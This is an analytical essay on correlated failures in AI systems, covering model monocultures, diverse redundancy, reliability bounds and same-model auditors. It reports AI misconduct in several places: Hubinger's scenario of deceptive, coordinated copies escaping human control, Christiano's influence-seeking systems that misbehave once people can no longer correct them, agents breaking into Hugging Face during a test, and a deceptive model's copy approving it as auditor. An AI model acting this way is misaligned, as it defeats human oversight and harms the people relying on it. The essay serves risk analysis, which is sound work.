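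The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warned in a white paper that flaws in widely used AI models could cause losses in many industries and countries at the same time, and that the total is hard to estimate with existing methods (Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*). According to The Royal Gazette, a newspaper in Bermuda, Gallagher Re advises reinsurers, which insure other insurers, to treat AI failures as a danger to the whole market and to limit how much they could owe in total.

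The reinsurer Swiss Re listed reliance on a small number of cloud and AI providers among the risks of AI, along with errors in the algorithms themselves, according to the trade publication Global Reinsurance. Such reliance also exposes businesses to outages, which Bommasani and colleagues raise as a risk in hiring. Over 60% of the Fortune 100 used HireVue's screening software as of May 2023, and a long outage there could delay recruitment at thousands of employers.

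A report by the insurer Zurich and the University of St Gallen, based on interviews with 50 experts between July and September 2026, examined dependencies that customers may not know they have. The experts warned that companies buying AI services from different suppliers may still get similar errors, according to Alexander Levi's article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Разные ИИ-сервисы могут совершать одинаковые ошибки* ("Different AI services can make the same mistakes"). The services might run on the same model, learn from similar data or make decisions on similar principles. Companies might not notice until complaints and lawsuits arrive, and insurers could then face many claims with a common origin, possibly more than the insurance market can pay.

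The report is based on expert opinion, not recorded losses. It recommends that companies find out which models and technologies the services they buy depend on, and choose which decisions an AI system may make without a person. It also recommends that they check whether they could reverse those decisions, replace the service, or switch it off without stopping essential work. According to Levi, the advice also includes not relying on insurance payments alone.

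## One closely audited model or several different ones

An operator can measure how often two models make the same ordinary mistakes, but it is much harder to measure how often both have a dangerous flaw that testing has missed, such as a goal their developers did not intend. The best-known arguments about such flaws come from essays that reason about future AI systems without data.

### A population that is all safe or all unsafe

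In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger expects AI systems to be much alike during a takeoff, when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He expects them to be especially similar in alignment, which is how well a system's goals match what people intended.

Hubinger's reasons are mostly economic. Training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so a company that has trained one can cheaply run many copies and adapt them to new jobs. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to license that model than to train a rival. Some will still train their own, perhaps because a government won't depend on another country's model, but they will probably copy a method that has already worked because a failed training run is so expensive. Developers will also use the first advanced systems to build later ones, which are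 likely to have similar goals. Less careful developers will eventually be able to afford equivalent systems, but he expects the leaders to be far ahead by then.

If he is right, nearly all systems will be aligned or nearly all will be misaligned. People with aligned AI would rarely have to fight or bargain with misaligned AI, because the two would seldom exist at the same time. Copies would also cooperate easily, which is dangerous if they are deceptive. They could all behave well until a joint attempt to escape human control would succeed, so people might never get the warning of an early, failed attempt.

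Hubinger's prediction resembles the fleet with a shared flaw, but it does not show that uniformity is worse. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of being misaligned. If the whole world uses one model, there is a 95% chance that no system is misaligned. If the world uses ten models whose chances are independent, the chance that none is misaligned falls to 60% (0.95¹⁰), but the chance that all ten are misaligned is practically zero. The diverse world is better if the aligned models can contain a misaligned one, but the uniform world is better if a single misaligned model can do irreparable damage.

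One commenter on the post doubted that similar algorithms lead to similar alignment. The commenter expected further training for particular jobs to affect alignment and to differ widely between jobs. Hubinger replied that once a model is capable enough to do every job, further training mostly determines which job it does and doesn't change its goals. Neither had evidence, but the answer matters to anyone who runs several adapted versions of one base model and counts them as diverse.

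They also disagreed about warnings. The commenter thought people could still learn of the danger if, for example, a deceptive system bungled its plan or a researcher demonstrated the deception. In the commenter's view, variety clearly mattered only if the warning had to come from a different AI system. Hubinger answered that uniformity also makes bungling less likely, since a coordinated attempt is harder to mess up, and that a system expecting a successor with similar goals has less reason to gamble before it is replaced. Part of the dispute was over what counts as a warning, because Hubinger counted only events that do real harm, while the commenter also counted deception that developers find in the laboratory.

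The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 acted together and got caught, which is a kind of warning. But an intrusion during a test is very different from the patient, coordinated deception Hubinger had in mind, so it does little to settle the argument.

### Failures that spread without shared weights

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, describes a joint failure that doesn't require copies in *What failure looks like* (2019). Training tries a vast number of possible ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. Some may aim at gaining influence, and these would score well because doing a job well is a good way to gain influence. Systems that behave this way would be useful and look harmless as long as people could correct them. Meanwhile, people would come to depend so heavily on automated systems that they could not recover if many failed at once.

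Christiano expects what he calls a "correlated automation failure" to start with a shock such as a war, a serious cyberattack or a natural disaster. A few systems go wrong, which makes conditions more unusual for the others, and more of them fail. Influence-seeking systems then have no reason to behave, because people can no longer punish them.

The failures in this story coincide because the systems face the same incentive and shock, and because each failure makes others more likely. Giving the systems different weights removes none of these causes. It would help only if some of the models did not seek influence and kept working in the crisis. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, so he describes a mechanism without estimating its probability. He thinks people could hardly withstand such a failure without a large and possibly very expensive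 effort to depend less on machines. An operator who buys a second model may still depend on AI just as much.

### Agreement among agents in one organisation

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, applies similar reasoning to systems that companies already build. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses the term monoculture collapse for several agents failing on the same inputs because they are built on the same or similar models. It distinguishes this from conformity, in which agents talk each other into a mistake. Stopping agents from communicating can prevent conformity but does not remove a blind spot they already share.

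The report illustrates the danger with an invented bank whose five fraud-detection agents are all adapted from one base model. Criminals find a pattern of wording that the base model misclassifies. All five agents miss it, and the system reports high confidence because they agree.

Suppose 1% of transactions are fraudulent, and each of the five agents misses 20% of frauds but never flags an honest transaction. If the agents' misses are independent, a transaction that all five clear has about a 1 in 310,000 chance of being fraudulent. If they all miss the same frauds, the chance is about 1 in 500, so a bank that wrongly assumed independence would underestimate the remaining fraud by a factor of more than 600.

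The report also notes that agents on one base model are easier to maintain and more predictable, and that making them different takes resources. Gradient Institute's later explainer, *Scaling Sameness*, says that monoculture collapse among agents was largely theoretical when the report came out and that evidence has since begun to confirm it. Its main evidence is the 60% agreement on wrong answers that Kim and colleagues measured. The gap between copies and different models in direct comparisons is stronger support.

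### How many flawed models it takes to do harm

Whether it is worth using several different models depends partly on auditing. Suppose a company audits one model closely and fixes whatever it finds, but a 5% chance remains that the model has a dangerous flaw. Either every copy has the flaw or none does. The company could instead divide the work among three different models, and the table shows the results under four assumptions. In the rows with shared risk, 40% of each model's chance of a flaw comes from a cause that affects all three, and the rest is independent.

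| Arrangement | At least one model flawed | Two or more flawed | All flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, full audit | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Three models, full audit of each, independent flaws | 0.143 | 0.007 | 0.0001 |
| Three models, audit budget split, independent flaws | 0.271 | 0.028 | 0.001 |
| Three models, full audit of each, 40% shared risk | 0.107 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| Three models, audit budget split, 40% shared risk | 0.209 | 0.051 | 0.040 |

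The row for one model repeats the same number because if one copy is flawed, they all are. With a split budget, each model is assumed to keep a flaw with probability 0.10.

The single model is safer in every row if one flawed model is enough to cause the harm, as when any agent could publish customers' records or delete a database that has no backup. Using three models raises the risk from 0.05 to between 0.107 and 0.271, because each additional model adds another chance of a flaw.

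If the harm requires most of the models to fail, as when they vote on each decision, using three independent models that each get a full audit cuts the risk about sevenfold, from 0.05 with one fully audited model to 0.007. Splitting one audit budget among the three raises the risk to 0.028, which is still lower than with one model. But if the three models also share 40% of their risk, the figure is 0.051, about the same as with one model.

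If the system fails only when every model fails, using different models always helps, but shared risk limits how much. Even if three audits of the remaining causes were perfectly separate, the chance that all three models are flawed could not fall below the shared risk, which is 0.02 with full audits.

Some harm grows in proportion to the number of bad decisions, as when each copy answers a different customer. The expected share of flawed copies is 0.05 for either one model or three fully audited models. It rises to 0.10 if the company splits one audit budget among three models, so diversity then doubles the average harm but makes the worst case less likely.

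The 40% is an assumption. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.39 between the models' flaws, close to the 0.40 that Begin and colleagues measured between different models' wrong answers, but quiz errors may be a poor guide to hidden flaws. Some shared risk is plausible because models may have learned from the same text or the same stronger model, and their developers may rely on the same safety methods. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that every alignment technique may fail under some conditions, so layering several techniques protects people only to the extent that their failures are uncorrelated. The same concern about correlated failures applies to a pool of models that were all made safe by one technique.

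Audits can create shared risk. Using the same tests on all three models is cheaper, but the tests will miss the same kinds of flaw in each. A company that does this may move from a row of the table that assumes independence to one with shared risk.

It is also uncertain how much splitting the budget weakens each audit. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of a dangerous flaw and a full audit finds three flaws in four, which leaves the table's risk of 0.05. If each day of auditing is equally likely to find a flaw that is still there, a third of the budget finds only 37% of flaws and leaves a risk of 0.126. The table's 0.10 is therefore right only if early days are more likely than later ones to find a remaining flaw. With independent flaws and majority voting, three models are still safer than one fully audited model as long as each has less than about a 13.5% chance of a hidden flaw.

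The table omits one advantage of each approach. Hedden and Raghavan noted that problems may be easier to find and remove when all decisions come from one algorithm. With different models, two flawed ones may have different triggers and so may never fail on the same day, whereas copies of one flawed model share the same trigger.

A company also has some control over which column applies. If an agent can transfer money alone, one flawed model is enough to lose the money. If a transfer needs approval from agents built on all three models, all three must be flawed for the money to be lost. However, this blocks more legitimate transfers. If each model wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate transfers independently, requiring all three approvals blocks 5.9% of them, while requiring any two approvals blocks about 0.1%. A company that uses three models and lets each act alone has more chances of a flaw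 without the protection of joint approval.

### One good version or several ordinary ones

Software engineers had a similar argument over how to spend a development budget. Les Hatton argued in 1997 that three versions of ordinary quality, voting on each answer, would be more reliable than one excellent version built for the same total cost. He accepted that the versions' failures would be correlated, and he thought the advantage of voting would grow as software improved.

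Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, tested that last assumption on data from two earlier experiments. They calculated how many times more often a single version fails than a vote of three. For the 27 student programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment, they imitated better development by removing the worst programs one at a time. For a project with 20 versions, they compared six test conditions, some of which simulated broken sensors.

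| Programs | Average failure rate of one version | Improvement from a vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 student programs | 0.00070 | 19 times |
| Worst one removed | 0.00035 | 11 times |
| Worst four removed | 0.00019 | 7 times |
| Worst fifteen removed | 0.000017 | 92 times |
| 20-version project, hardest condition | 0.029 | 12 times |
| 20-version project, second-hardest condition | 0.0064 | 64 times |
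| 20-version project, easiest condition | 0.000038 | 2 times |

The student programs broadly support Hatton, because voting helped most among the best of them. In contrast, voting in the other project helped least when the versions were most reliable. Littlewood and colleagues admit that neither experiment was designed to answer the question. They conclude that better software can make failures either more or less dependent, and that nobody can tell in advance which will happen.

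The student figures are also less regular than the overall trend suggests. Removing the worst program cut the advantage from 19 to 11, because voting had been compensating for it. The 92 comes from 12 programs with so few remaining failures that a handful of tests could change it greatly.

According to the blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), the computer scientist Lui Sha found in 2001 that a project with limited time should almost always build one program rather than three.

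The choice depends heavily on how quickly extra effort reduces failures. Suppose one version built with the whole budget fails on one input in 1,000. If the failure rate is inversely proportional to effort, each of three versions built on a third of the budget fails on three in 1,000. Even if voting cuts that rate only by a factor of 19, the vote fails on about 0.16 inputs in 1,000, about a sixth of the single version's rate.

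Now suppose that each extra month of work removes the same fraction of the remaining failures. A version with a third of the budget would then fail on one input in ten (the cube root of 1 in 1,000). A majority vote of three such versions would fail on 2.8% of inputs even if their failures were independent, 28 times the single version's rate. If the system fails only when all three do, it matches the single version when failures are independent and does worse with any positive correlation.

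Other companies have already paid to train the language models an operator buys. The operator still has to evaluate, secure and maintain each one, and may have to accept a weaker model to get diversity. In the coding experiments by Nogueira and colleagues, choosing a better model would usually have helped more than choosing several.

### A tested system with a simple backup

*Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2009) describes another way to use a second system. It pairs a complicated system, which engineers expect to fail occasionally, with one so simple that it may have no faults at all. Either can put the equipment into a safe state, so harm requires both to fail.

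One example is the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code and does much more than shut down the reactor, so nobody claimed that it was free of faults. The requirement was at most one failure per 1,000 occasions when the reactor needs it. The backup does far less and is hard-wired, so it does not depend on software.

Let pA be the chance that the complicated system fails on a random occasion, and pB the chance that the simple system has any fault at all. Littlewood and Rushby prove that

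chance that both fail ≤ pA × pB.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two separately built programs is normally a mistake, because both tend to fail on the same hard inputs. It is valid here because pB is the probability that the simple system has any fault at all, and an input that is hard for the complicated system gives no information about that. To be cautious, Littlewood and Rushby assume that a simple system with a fault fails every time the complicated one does. If pA is 1 in 1,000 and pB is 1 in 100, the probability that both systems fail on a given occasion is at most 1 in 100,000.

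In practice, an assessor doesn't know pA and pB exactly, and one misunderstanding could make both estimates wrong. For example, the engineers may have misjudged which conditions require a shutdown. Littlewood and Rushby put all such doubts into a third number, C, and assume that both systems are certain to fail if a common misunderstanding exists. The bound then becomes approximately

C + pA × pB.

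With C at 1 in 100,000, the total risk in the example is 2 in 100,000. Improving either system further helps little, because half of the remaining risk comes from C.

Evidence for pB would come from extensive testing and from formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. If the final checks find even one fault, the simple system can't be faultless, and Littlewood and Rushby say engineers must replace all of it. A proof also can't show that the specification is right, and Littlewood and Rushby report that wrong requirements seem to be the main cause of failure in many safety-critical systems.

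No developer can make such a claim for a large language model, so a second model cannot take the simple system's place. A short program that rejects any payment above a fixed limit might be able to. The company would then have only one model to audit, and the program can be far easier to check than a second model. This works only where someone can define the dangerous action precisely, which is possible for payments but hardly possible for misleading medical advice.

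The result also assumes that dangerous situations arise at random. If an attacker can always find an input that defeats the model, pA is effectively 1, and the bound rises to pB, the chance that the simple check has a fault. The same would be true if the model itself were looking for a way past the check. The guarantee is still useful, but it depends entirely on the simple check.

### Regulators' limits on what engineers may claim

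Regulators of critical systems have long had to decide how much credit to give to testing and how much to a second system. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, describe nuclear plant protection as commonly using parallel, diverse channels, each of which reads the plant's data separately and can trigger a shutdown. Littlewood and Rushby add that the channels often measure different physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow. This protects against a misleading measurement as well as a programming fault. Two AI models reading the same corrupted database would have no such protection against bad data.

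According to Littlewood and Rushby, British assessors also commonly refuse to credit any system with a failure probability below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, whatever the evidence. For civil nuclear systems, the recommended limit is 1 in 100,000 for faults that could affect several channels at once. Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 occasions therefore cannot be credited with failing together only once in a million.

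In Littlewood and Rushby's account, testing can support a claim that a single program's failure rate is as low as about 1 in 10,000, if the test cases occur as often as they would in real use and the testers can recognise a wrong answer. For 99% confidence, an assessor needs about 4,600 tests without a failure to claim a rate of 1 in 1,000, and about 46,000 to claim 1 in 10,000. Thorough testing of one system can therefore be enough for moderate targets. Stricter targets need more, such as a different second channel or a system simple enough for engineers to analyse completely.

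Aviation sets reliability targets too strict to verify by testing. The standard Littlewood and Rushby quote requires the worst failures to be so unlikely that none is expected during the entire operating life of all aircraft of a type. Engineers support the claim that an aircraft meets this standard with a structured argument, backed by evidence about the design, the development process and possible common causes of failure. Airbus uses diverse software in its flight controls, and Littlewood and Rushby report that it has apparently had no critical failures in extensive service. They add that such experience comes only after years of operation and doesn't easily yield a figure for reliability. Regulators can accept diversity as part of the argument without accepting that the different versions fail independently.

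These limits would be demanding for AI agents because agents act so often, whereas a reactor rarely needs an emergency shutdown. If 10,000 copies each made 100 decisions a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean ten failures every day. An operator could tolerate that for routine errors but not for irreversible ones, which a separate check would have to stop.

Popov and colleagues also noticed that interest in diversity had grown because companies were buying more ready-made products without complete development records, and because alternatives without software were disappearing. Businesses that buy language models are in a similar position, since developers disclose little about training. Adding a second model is one response, but two poorly documented models may share an origin that neither developer has revealed.

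### Auditors that are copies of the audited model

Companies increasingly use language models to check the work of other models, so the auditor may have the same weights as the model it audits. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) studies this problem in software security, where AI systems now write programs, review them and attack them to find weaknesses. The usual safeguard is a check by a separate organisation, and Ghanem cites an IEEE standard that requires technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer. Two organisations can meet all three conditions and still have the same blind spots because they license the same model.

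His calculation extends Eckhardt and Lee's. Let b(x) be the chance that the builder introduces a flaw on task x, and t(x) the chance that the checker misses it. Over all tasks,

chance that a flaw escapes = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t).

The covariance is positive if the checker tends to miss flaws on the same tasks where the builder tends to introduce them. This is likely when both are the same model, because the builder's mistakes are often things that model treats as correct.

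Ghanem proposes to measure the overlap by dividing the actual rate of escaped flaws by the rate expected if the builder and checker failed independently. Suppose the builder introduces flaws in 10% of programs, and the checker misses 20% of the flaws that other people planted. If the failures were independent, flaws would escape in 2% of programs. If they actually escape in 6%, the ratio is 3, and the checker is missing 60% of the builder's flaws. A company that tested its checker only on planted flaws would think it caught 80% of flaws, when it catches only 40% of the builder's.

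Ghanem reports that AI systems in a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, found 54 of 63 planted weaknesses without human help. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software. These results show that the tools work, but they do not measure how many flaws a tool would miss in programs written by the same model the tool uses.

Ghanem presents shared blind spots across all three jobs as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is still indirect. He cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs from nine models, which found that at least 62% had security weaknesses and that the models made broadly the same kinds of error. He also cites research showing that models recognise and favour their own outputs when judging. Kim and colleagues found a similar bias in AI judges.

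Using a copy of a model to audit it can weaken the case for a single model. In the earlier example, a new model had a 20% chance of a dangerous flaw, and an audit that missed a quarter of flaws left a 5% risk. If the auditor is a copy that misses 60% of flaws, the risk is 12%. Having ten copies repeat the audit would help only with flaws that a copy sometimes notices, because all ten have the same weights and would miss the rest.

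Deliberate concealment would be worse than a blind spot. If a model had learned to hide an unintended goal, a copy acting as its auditor might share that goal and so have a reason to approve the model. Christiano similarly argues that people may need machine learning to detect influence-seeking systems that can outthink humans, but that training the detectors could make them influence-seeking too. Using a different model as the auditor reduces this risk only if its training did not lead to the same result.

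Ghanem and Gradient Institute both recommend checks that work differently from the model. Fixed-rule programs and mathematical proofs can find certain kinds of flaw regardless of what any language model outputs. People can judge whether the specification asks for the right thing, which checking work against that specification cannot show. But a person who reads the AI's verdict first may repeat its mistakes, so Ghanem does not assume human review is independent. Gradient Institute also suggests treating unanimity among agents as a possible warning sign when the case is new or ambiguous.

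An auditor built on a different model can be worth adding even if it is weaker than a copy of the audited model. Suppose the copy misses 60% of the audited model's flaws, and a weaker model from another developer misses 70%. If the company can use only one, the copy is the better choice. If it uses both and their misses are independent, only 42% of the flaws escape both. Either auditor can raise the alarm alone, so adding the weaker one costs money and produces more false alarms but cannot hide a flaw that the copy has found. Variety is therefore easier to justify among auditors than among the models that do the work, where each added model may bring a new flaw. This assumes that the auditors can only report problems, not act on them.
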